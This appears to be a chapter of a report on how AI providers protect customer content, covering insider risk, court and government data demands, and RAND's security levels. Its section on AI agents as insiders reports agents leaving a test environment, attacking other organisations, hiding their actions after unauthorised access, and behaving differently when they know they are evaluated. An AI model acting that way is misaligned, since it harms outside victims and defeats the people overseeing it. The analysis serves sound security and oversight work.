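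The record so far favours the largest providers over the smaller hosts. In the Mixpanel, TanStack and Cathedral incidents, intruders reached the edges of OpenAI and Anthropic but, by those companies' accounts, did not reach customers' prompts. This suggests that both companies keep customer content well apart from their office systems. DeepSeek and Fireworks did expose customer content. But most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies' own statements, and a disclosed incident shows only that one attempt at least partly succeeded. To place a provider in the table, a customer would also need to know how many serious attempts it had repelled.

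## Insiders: staff, contractors and AI agents

Outside attackers spend much of their effort getting access that some of the provider's own people already have. An insider is a person or program that could abuse its authorised access to the provider's systems. A provider can't bar every insider from customer content, because some have to read it to do their jobs.

### Who can read customer content, and why

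Misuse reviewers have the clearest need to read customers' conversations. A classifier may flag a request to find flaws in a program, but it often can't tell whether the request comes from a security team testing its own product or a criminal studying somebody else's, so a person reads the conversation and decides. Security firms, banks' fraud departments and drug companies probably set off the filters more often than businesses such as bakeries, so reviewers see a disproportionate share of their conversations. These customers also have more to lose if a reviewer leaks what they read.

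On-call engineers can fix most faults from error codes and timings, without reading anything a customer wrote. Occasionally a fault appears only with one particular request, and an engineer has to read that request. Their permissions usually give them much more access than this work requires. An engineer who can restart a server and inspect its memory can often read whatever data passes through it.

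When a customer reports a problem such as a cut-off answer or a missing file, support staff usually need to see only that customer's conversation. Contractors do some of the same work, especially misuse review, because the volume of flagged material varies and the material is in many languages. Another company hires and supervises them, so the provider relies on that company's judgement about whom to trust.

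In 2025, OpenAI's privacy terms for businesses let employees see API data for engineering support, misuse investigations and legal compliance. Contractors could see it only for misuse review. According to Anthropic's help pages at the time, staff could not see conversations by default, unless a user had submitted one as feedback or designated safety staff needed it to enforce the usage rules. Neither company said how many people had such access.

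Since the autumn of 2026, the labs have also admitted embedded evaluators, independent researchers who study a company's models and safety practices from within. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. OpenAI has been more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site with access to a handful of models, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety documents. OpenAI approves each person and supplies the devices. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and also study the models it uses internally. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

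Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees. A customer worried only about its own secrets might prefer the narrower access, since evaluators come to study models and nothing in Transluce's published terms gives them customers' conversations. But customers can't inspect a provider's internal controls, and an evaluator with wide access could do it for them.

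### Carelessness, self-interest and states

Careless insiders mean no harm, but they may paste a customer's log into the wrong channel or publish a folder they thought was private, as Anthropic's staff did twice in March 2026. In 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers published a link to some training data that also opened internal files. By the time Wiz found the exposure in 2023, it covered 38 terabytes, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. Because people don't hide such mistakes, automatic checks can catch many of them.

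Self-interested insiders are motivated by money, a better job, revenge or curiosity. In 2010 Google fired an engineer who had used his access to spy on the accounts of teenagers he knew. An AI provider's staff have further temptations. For example, an employee who read about a merger in a customer's chats could buy shares before it was announced.

A state can recruit an employee with money, place its own person in a job, or threaten somebody's family. Coercion is especially hard to guard against because an employee with no debts or grievances and a clean record may still have parents in that country. Remote work has made placement easier. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Koreans using stolen or false identities had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Most were earning wages for the regime, but some stole data, and one victim was a defence contractor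 that develops AI equipment. An insider working for a capable state belongs near the top of RAND's scale of attackers.

### Two hundred people or twenty

Suppose 200 people can read customer content, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of abusing that access in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18 percent chance of at least one abuse. With 20 people, the chance is 2 percent. Over five years, the chance rises to about 63 percent for 200 people and 10 percent for 20. The 0.1 percent is an assumption, as providers don't publish a real rate, but the example shows that a provider can hire very trustworthy people and still expect abuse if it gives enough of them access.

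The calculation also assumes that the 200 people act independently. That is reasonable for people who snoop out of curiosity, but not if a round of layoffs angers a whole team or word gets round that nobody reads the access logs, because abuses then come in clusters. If the average risk per person stays the same, clustering makes both a year with no abuse and a year with several abuses more likely.

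Recruiters cause a different problem, because they choose whom to approach and can keep trying. If each person has a 1 percent chance of accepting an offer and a recruiter approaches all 200, the chance that at least one accepts is about 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. In practice, somebody would probably report the recruiter before everyone had been approached, which is a good reason to make reporting easy.

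Cutting the number of people with access helps less if each remaining person can open more. Twenty reviewers who can open every customer's files create the same expected exposure as 200 who can each open a tenth of them. Abuse is rarer with the smaller team, but one bad reviewer could take every customer's files. A provider has to limit both the number of people with access and how much each can open.

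### What insiders have done

The best-known theft of user data on behalf of a state took place at Twitter. In 2015 Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running, looked up more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia, including those of critics of its government. The data included phone numbers and internet addresses, which can reveal who is behind an anonymous account. His job gave him no reason to look at it. Twitter confronted him that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, had accepted a luxury watch and several hundred thousand dollars. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

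Criminals have bought access in the same way. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its support contractors outside the United States. The contractors, who had access to customer data so they could answer customers, copied the details of nearly 70,000 people. The thieves demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the thieves' arrest. It estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million.

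The known insider cases at AI companies mostly involve the companies' own secrets. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. He began uploading the files in May 2022, but Google found those uploads only in late December 2023, when it reviewed his network history after learning that he had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese startup. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI.

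OpenAI has dismissed staff at least twice for allegedly leaking or mishandling its own information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* covers the first case, from 2024. In October 2026, the company fired three more people from its safety team. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes the company's accusation that they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. This was company information, not customers' data.

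The three dispute OpenAI's account. One of them was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and he says the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI's statement to Fortune cited a pattern of misconduct without giving details and did not link the dismissals to METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the dispute matters for security either way, because a company relies on frightened or suspicious employees to report a real spy, and the three warn that such firings make colleagues afraid to speak up.

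OpenAI has also reportedly dismissed members of its insider risk team, which works to keep model weights and other software secrets inside the company (Zafar, *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*).

Few cases are known of insiders at AI providers taking customer content, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A company that loses its own designs knows what it has lost and has every reason to investigate and sue. When an employee copies a customer's file, the customer bears most of the loss but can't see the logs that would reveal the copying.

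### Defences, and what they leave open

The first defence is least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires. It would have kept Alzabarah away from users' phone numbers. But it doesn't stop people from abusing the access they do need. A misuse reviewer, for example, can sell material from the review queue without bypassing any technical control. Only a system that needs no human review would remove that risk.

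Providers can also require a second person to approve each access. If two people each independently have a 0.1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are is one in a million. But this safeguard only works if the approver reads each request. An engineer who gets forty requests in a night shift will start to approve them without reading them, which lets a dishonest colleague get access without an accomplice.

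Time-limited access expires after a few hours or when the task ends, so that old permissions don't pile up. Forlini reports the account of Jasmine Wang, one of the employees OpenAI fired, who says the company told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did. If she is right, automatic expiry would have prevented the dispute. Time limits don't stop someone from copying files while their access is still valid.

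Access logs record who opened what, which deters people who expect to be caught and lets investigators work out the damage afterwards. But Google had records of Ding's uploads for well over a year before anyone acted on them. Somebody has to review the logs, and the people they record must not be able to edit them. An engineer who runs the machines can often get around both the logs and the permissions, so some providers are turning to hardware that hides data from its own operator.

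Vetting people before they start work can expose a false identity or a serious debt, but their circumstances change after they are hired. Contractors may have passed only their own employer's checks.

The cloud companies have published more detail about these controls than the model makers have. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, reviewers worked on specially secured computers and needed a manager's approval for each period of access. Reviewers for services based in the European Economic Area had to be located there too. Google Cloud offers customers a log of its staff's access to their data and, for many services, the right to approve access beforehand. These options are valuable because they let customers see the evidence, but customers have to opt in, and there are exceptions.

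Anthropic's best-documented controls protect its model weights rather than customer content. When it tightened security in May 2025, it described two-person authorisation for access to the weights. It may well protect customer content with equal care, but a buyer should ask, because a rule about access to the weights doesn't automatically cover the misuse-review queue. Outside evaluators can't fully settle the matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned AI's effect on research and not customer data, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

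### AI agents as insiders

Providers and customers now give agents some of the access that used to belong to employees. An agent that investigates outages needs the logs an on-call engineer would read, and an agent that answers support tickets needs the customer's conversation. An agent with standing access, which stays in place between tasks, has an insider's powers all the time.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should plan for the risks from AI models as they do for those from powerful employees. He starts from the fact that engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to a particular piece of code, as they could with older software. Even a model that isn't malicious can be dangerous, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under somebody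 else's control. He concludes that companies must assume a model is compromised and limit its access with controls outside the model, where it can't alter them. An authorised person should be able to stop the model in the middle of a task, and companies should record every meaningful action without relying on the model's own account.

The argument is sound and applies to Microsoft's own models too, though Microsoft's chief executive has a commercial interest in making it because the company sells tools for managing agents. Outside controls have the same limit as least privilege. They can keep an agent away from the payroll files, but an agent that is allowed to read a contract can still misuse what is in it.

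Agents also differ from employees in ways that change the earlier calculation. Nobody can bribe an agent, but instructions hidden in a document it reads may redirect it, and the threat of prison won't deter it. If 10,000 agents are copies of one model, an input that misleads one will probably mislead many of the others, so the abuses could all happen within the same hour. For the same reason, another copy of the same model makes a poor second approver. Nadella recommends using different models to check each other, but warns that one opaque model watching another leaves people with "nested black boxes".

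Testing AI agents is the nearest equivalent of vetting staff, and it has a similar weakness. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of being evaluated or overseen affects how they behave, much as job applicants behave well in interviews.

The labs' own disclosures show that the danger is real. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a confined test environment and attacked another company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) mentions later incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites a finding by the firm Asymmetric Security that OpenAI's agents hid their actions after gaining unauthorised access to government websites. In these cases the agents went into other organisations' systems and did not search customers' stored prompts. But an agent that can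 hide its actions from an outside victim could also do so inside the provider, which is a strong reason to store the logs where no agent can change them.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators examine how AI companies monitor their internal agents and what permissions those agents hold. It also calls for detailed public reports at least quarterly. These would help customers, who would also need prompt warnings. Rankiteo's *OpenAI Vendor Cyber Rating & Cyber Score* dates one OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health-statistics portal to 18 June 2026. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox.

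## Courts and governments that can demand the data

A court can order a provider to hand over customer data, whereas a thief or a dishonest employee has to get round the provider's controls. The provider must produce a readable copy of any file it holds and can read, including an encrypted file if it has the key. If only the customer has the key, the provider can produce only scrambled data, and if it has already deleted the file, it has nothing to produce.

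What a demand can expose therefore depends mostly on how long the provider keeps the data. Suppose the developer at the payments company sent a prompt through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface on 1 June. If a demand arrives on 20 June, the prompt is probably still in the misuse log. By 10 July the log entry has gone, but any file the developer uploaded and forgot is still stored. A court can also order a provider to stop deleting data, and OpenAI's 30-day limit has an exception for legal duties, which a judge used on a very large scale in 2025.

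### The preservation order of May 2025

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI models, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws entitled them to have erased, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. Wang thought it was too early to decide whether such a broad order was proportionate.

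OpenAI (2025) objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. District Judge Sidney Stein let it stand in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers using ZDR. A 20-person accountancy firm on a Team plan would therefore have had its deleted chats preserved, while a bank on an Enterprise plan would not.

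The order did not affect Enterprise or ZDR customers, for different reasons. OpenAI did store Enterprise chats, but Wang clarified on 27 May that her order excluded them. A judge in another case might include them. OpenAI had no stored ZDR data to preserve, but a court may be able to order a provider to start saving it. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-search site, to start saving user data that had previously passed only briefly through its servers' memory. The publishers' case produced no such order for ZDR traffic.

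OpenAI and the publishers later negotiated an end to the order. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) released OpenAI from saving new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named, wherever the users were. Most look like small news sites, but the list includes the Deccan Herald, an established Indian newspaper. A business can therefore have its account singled out in a lawsuit between other companies.

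### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the chats, and first asked for 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million, with personal details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that, as the publishers conceded, more than 99.99 percent had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed their work. It proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld Wang's rejection of that proposal in January 2026.

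The judges reasoned that chats containing none of the publishers' text could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. According to the National Law Review, Wang considered three safeguards sufficient for privacy: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting what the parties could do with the evidence through a protective order.

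She turned out to be right about relevance, because OpenAI relied on the same sample when it asked for judgment without a trial in September 2026. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The expert needed the conversations without copying to calculate that rate.

The privacy problem was still real. The sample came from consumer accounts, so it included a company's prompts only if somebody had used a personal account for work. Removing personal details from such a chat would still leave the company's secrets in it, and the newspapers' lawyers could read them, although OpenAI restricted copying and printing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) quotes a critic of OpenAI's privacy argument, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger, who said that a company that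 really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data in the first place.

The demands have since grown. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of obstructing access to datasets and logs (AP). OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). In early November the court had still not ruled on the main fair-use question (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). In a separate case, Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations.

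### A company's own lawsuits

Most businesses are more likely to be asked for these records in a lawsuit of their own. If a supplier sues the payments company, the supplier's lawyers can ask the company for relevant prompts, just as they would ask for emails. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting those prompts. Storing six years of coding sessions may help the company's auditors, but it also means an opponent can request material from that whole period.

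A customer's opponent in a lawsuit might seek the data from the provider instead of the customer. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas that California courts have issued or endorsed and, where the law allows, tells the user before disclosing anything. It may object if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the data from the other side. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally forbids email hosts from giving civil litigants the contents of messages. It's less clear how far the act protects conversations with an AI model, because the provider is at the other end of the conversation rather than just carrying it between two people.

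### Warrants, letters and gag orders

American investigators have a wider choice of tools:

| Tool | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury | Account details, such as a name and email address |
| Search warrant | A judge who finds probable cause | Stored prompts, answers and files |
| Preservation request | The investigating agency | Nothing yet, but the provider keeps a copy for 90 days while the agency seeks an order |
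| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Limited information about a user's identity |
| Individual order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | A secret court that finds probable cause | Content belonging to a foreign power or its agent |

A company might never learn that a government has demanded its data. The FBI can attach a gag order to a national security letter if it certifies that disclosure could harm national security or an investigation. The provider can challenge the gag in court, but the customer can't challenge a letter it doesn't know about. Judges can also order providers to keep warrants secret. In 2016 Microsoft sued the US government over nearly 2,600 secrecy orders it had received in 18 months, about two-thirds of which had no end date. It dropped the case the next year, after the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit such orders.

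The department also advised prosecutors in 2017 to seek a business's data from the business itself, where practical, rather than from its cloud host. Anthropic asks agencies to do the same, and notifies customers of requests unless it believes the law forbids it or there is an emergency. A business that receives the warrant itself can have its lawyers object before it hands over the data, for instance because the files contain legal advice.

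Zero data retention (ZDR) is good protection against a warrant for stored records. It helps less against orders for live interception. American judges can issue these orders in criminal and intelligence cases, and the orders can require a provider to give technical assistance. Courts have hardly tested how much an AI provider would have to rebuild its systems to comply.

### Section 702

Foreign customers have worried most about Section 702 of FISA, because it let the government choose targets without a court order for each one. The secret court approved general procedures for up to a year, and the government then directed American providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The government could target people who were neither criminals nor spies, as long as it expected to get foreign intelligence from them. Foreign intelligence can include information about foreign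 affairs, so an executive at a state-linked energy company could in principle qualify.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. Existing directives remain binding until they expire, and the court can still hold a provider in contempt for disobeying one, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress sits in January, and Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) describes a plan to do so through the annual defence bill.

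Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want a warrant requirement first. The version before Congress covers searches for Americans' information in data the agencies have already collected, so it would do little for a company in Munich. Letting the law expire would help that company more, because the government would then generally need an individual order, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Few ordinary businesses fit that description. American agencies would still have other powers to spy outside the United States.

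### How often governments ask

The published numbers of government requests are small but growing quickly. OpenAI received 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 for the first half of 2026, about 11 times as many as 18 months before. Requests to Anthropic are much rarer. It had none in the first half of 2025, and its newest published report covers the second half of that year.

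| Provider and period | Requests for content | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (disclosed data in 10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

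In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, a tiny fraction of its hundreds of millions of users. Neither company reports businesses and consumers separately, so a corporate customer can't work out how likely its own data is to be disclosed. The counts cover only government requests, so they wouldn't include the 108 million conversations covered by the two production orders in the publishers' civil lawsuit.

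Company reports on national security demands are even less informative, because the government lets companies publish the numbers only in broad bands and after a delay. For 2024, Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives, aimed at between 0 and 99 accounts.

### The case for lawful access

People plan crimes with AI models as they do with phones and email. The first publicly known warrant for ChatGPT prompts came to light in October 2025. American investigators wanted data about the suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about his use of ChatGPT. A system that could never produce such records would protect him as well as every other user.

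Companies need evidence too. Suppose a software firm believes that a former engineer took its code to a rival and pasted it into a coding agent there. If the engineer has wiped the laptop, the agent's transcripts may be the only proof. The firm would then want the rival's prompts preserved, even though it wants its own deleted promptly.

A provider's deletion settings could also destroy evidence against the provider. OpenAI was the defendant in the publishers' case, and the logs recorded how its own product behaved. If courts always deferred to a defendant's promises to its users, a company could defeat many claims by promising to delete everything quickly.

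These arguments justify a warrant for one account better than an order to preserve the deleted chats of millions of people. Those users had hardly any say in the order. When one ChatGPT user asked to join the publishers' case to defend the privacy of his conversations, Wang refused. The October 2025 agreement covered new data only from named accounts, which suggests that the parties could have managed with a narrower order from the start.

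### Data stored abroad

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant didn't cover data stored in Ireland. Congress overrode that result with the CLOUD Act of 2018. A provider subject to American jurisdiction now has to produce data within its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. This can include a European provider that does enough business in the United States. Investigators still need a warrant for content, and the Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data it has no key for.

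The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with another country's law, but only for certain foreign customers and only if that country has a data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Elsewhere, the provider has to rely on a judge's general willingness to respect foreign law. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

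When a US court can demand their data from an AI provider, foreign governments and the companies that work closely with them face a question of sovereignty. A French ministry can appeal a French court order, and French voters can change the law, but neither can do much about a sealed order from a judge in Virginia. The two governments may also be in a trade dispute or bidding for the same contract when the order arrives.

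Relying on American providers carries another risk. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government later lifted the restrictions but could reimpose them, according to the German broadcaster DW. One condition for lifting them was that Anthropic report malicious activity to the US government. The published terms don't make clear how much of a foreign customer's content such a report could contain. This matters to foreign security firms because their ordinary work resembles hacking.

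### Chinese law

Chinese providers have broader legal duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A Chinese provider that holds the only key to its customers' files, as Z.ai did for ZCode's uploads, could comply with a demand from Chinese authorities for those files.

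Chinese officials point out that the intelligence law also requires agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. American rules also impose secrecy and broad duties, so the two systems differ partly in degree. But American providers can contest orders before independent judges and sometimes win, as Microsoft did in 2016, and they publish at least rough counts of the orders they receive. China has no comparable public record of companies refusing intelligence requests, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese agencies ask AI providers for customer content often, rarely or never. The concern is about data sent to the company, so it doesn't apply in the same way to Chinese open-weight models that customers run on their own machines.

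### What data residency changes

Providers usually respond to foreign customers' concerns by offering data residency, a promise to keep customer content in a chosen region. OpenAI offers it in ten regions and charges 10 percent more for eligible models released since March 2026. In the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, it can also run models in the region. In Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, the promise covers only storage, and OpenAI may process and temporarily store content outside the region.

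Location does matter for some purposes. It can help a bank satisfy a regulator that wants records kept in the country, and it simplifies compliance with European limits on exporting personal data. It may also affect where a private litigant has to send a demand. For example, OpenAI requires civil demands about users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland to go through its Irish company, under Irish and international rules of service.

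The CLOUD Act covers data that a provider controls, regardless of where it is stored. If engineers in San Francisco can retrieve a file from a server in Frankfurt, an American judge can probably order the company to produce it, and contracting with an Irish subsidiary may not prevent that. OpenAI requires customers who want their data stored outside the United States to first get approval for zero data retention or another arrangement that keeps most content out of the misuse logs. This requirement protects foreign customers more than the storage location does, because it reduces what any government can obtain, wherever the servers are.

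Choosing where data is stored can even increase the number of governments that can demand it. If a company stores its files in the United Arab Emirates with an American provider, Emirati authorities can demand them, and the provider is still subject to American courts.

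## How strong a provider's security has to be

Better security keeps out thieves and limits what dishonest staff can take, but it doesn't help a provider resist a valid court order. How strong it needs to be depends on the attacker. Measures that stop a teenager with downloaded tools would hardly slow an intelligence service, and anything that might stop such a service is expensive enough to change how a company works.

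### RAND's five levels

The usual security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on how to stop thieves copying a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's filters or monitoring. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, listed 38 methods of attack, and divided attackers into five groups by skill and resources. Each security level (SL) describes the defences a system needs against one group, and includes those of the levels below.

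| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Guarded data centres, a dedicated system for encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
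| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outflow built into hardware, encryption of data in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

SL4 is meant to stop attackers who can run more than 100 such operations a year, and SL5 the handful of operations that a leading state cares about most.

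A system can meet its security level and still be breached by repeated attempts. If "most" at SL4 means that the system stops nine in ten operations, and a provider faces five independent operations in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41 percent.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements that nobody has tested properly. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with the methods then available. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres at that level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national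 programme to reach SL5.

### Whether customers' secrets raise the level

RAND deliberately left source code, training data and other assets out of its study. But it grouped attackers by capability, so the same five groups can be used to assess the theft of customer content. Deciding which groups would attempt that theft is harder.

A state that steals weights avoids the cost of training a model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, models that are now old and small. The state can also use the stolen model for work the provider would block, such as designing weapons. But the weights lose value as newer models appear, and for most ordinary purposes a state could rent the model through a front company.

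A state can't rent a foreign turbine maker's designs, or the lowest price a mining company will accept for a licence. To get those, it would have to break into each company or find somebody who holds copies. Stolen credentials may be even more useful, because a state that wants to be able to disrupt a power grid in a crisis needs access beforehand. States do target pooled records with little resale value. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed the theft of background-check records on about 21.5 million people, which American officials blamed on China.

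Whether the secrets are worth more than the weights probably depends on the state doing the spying. A government whose own companies make good models gains less from another one and may well prefer the secrets, while a government without an AI industry would probably take the weights. Stolen weights could be worse for the public, because misuse of a powerful model can hurt people who have never dealt with the provider. That is a good reason for labs to concentrate on protecting weights, but it doesn't make customer content less attractive to a spy.

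Customers' secrets also matter if they are worth less than the model weights, because they can attract additional attacks. Suppose the weights attract five serious operations a year and customer content attracts five more from equally capable groups. With the same defences, which stop nine in ten operations, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year rises from 41 percent to 65 percent.

However, a state that wants one company's designs can attack that company directly, since its security is unlikely to be above SL2. Attacking the provider makes sense if the company is unusually well defended, or if the state wants material from many companies at once. State actors are therefore hardly a concern for a bakery's prompts, but they matter a great deal for a provider whose customers include arms manufacturers, banks and electricity companies.

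SL3 looks like the minimum for any provider that holds other companies' secrets, because RAND's SL2 doesn't cover attacks by insiders. The largest providers have enough customers doing sensitive work to need SL4. SL5 would be appropriate for a few government and defence users, but no provider can currently supply it.

### One level for everything?

A provider could set its security according to the most valuable thing it holds. That rule suits machines that answer requests, because they hold the model weights and the customer's text in memory together, and an attacker with full control could take either, but it would be wasteful for the system that books meeting rooms.

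The rule is most useful for catching copies that a provider has overlooked. RAND warns that a less secure copy of the weights can undo otherwise comprehensive protection, and customer content is copied to many more places, including misuse logs, caches and support tools. A provider could protect its weights at SL4 while its engineers debug from a log of prompts protected only at SL2. DeepSeek's unprotected database of chats wouldn't have met SL1.

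RAND's newer work supports setting security levels separately for different assets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend the scale to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and this know-how at level 2 if it judges the weights to be the more likely target. They also found the know-how harder to protect, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

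Customer secrets are more like that know-how than like weights. They are small and exist in many places, and a person can remember the important part. The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means reducing how many people and machines hold each piece of information. This should suit customer content fairly well, because one customer's files seldom need to be combined with another's, whereas researchers who work on the same model need to talk to each other.

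### How fast each asset can leave

Weights are huge, and customers never need a copy. A provider can therefore cap the amount of data that leaves the machines holding them. The time a thief needs is the size of the asset divided by the cap:

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 20 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 19 months |
| A source-code repository | 1 gigabyte | 17 minutes | 14 hours |
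| An access key | 100 bytes | 0.1 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |

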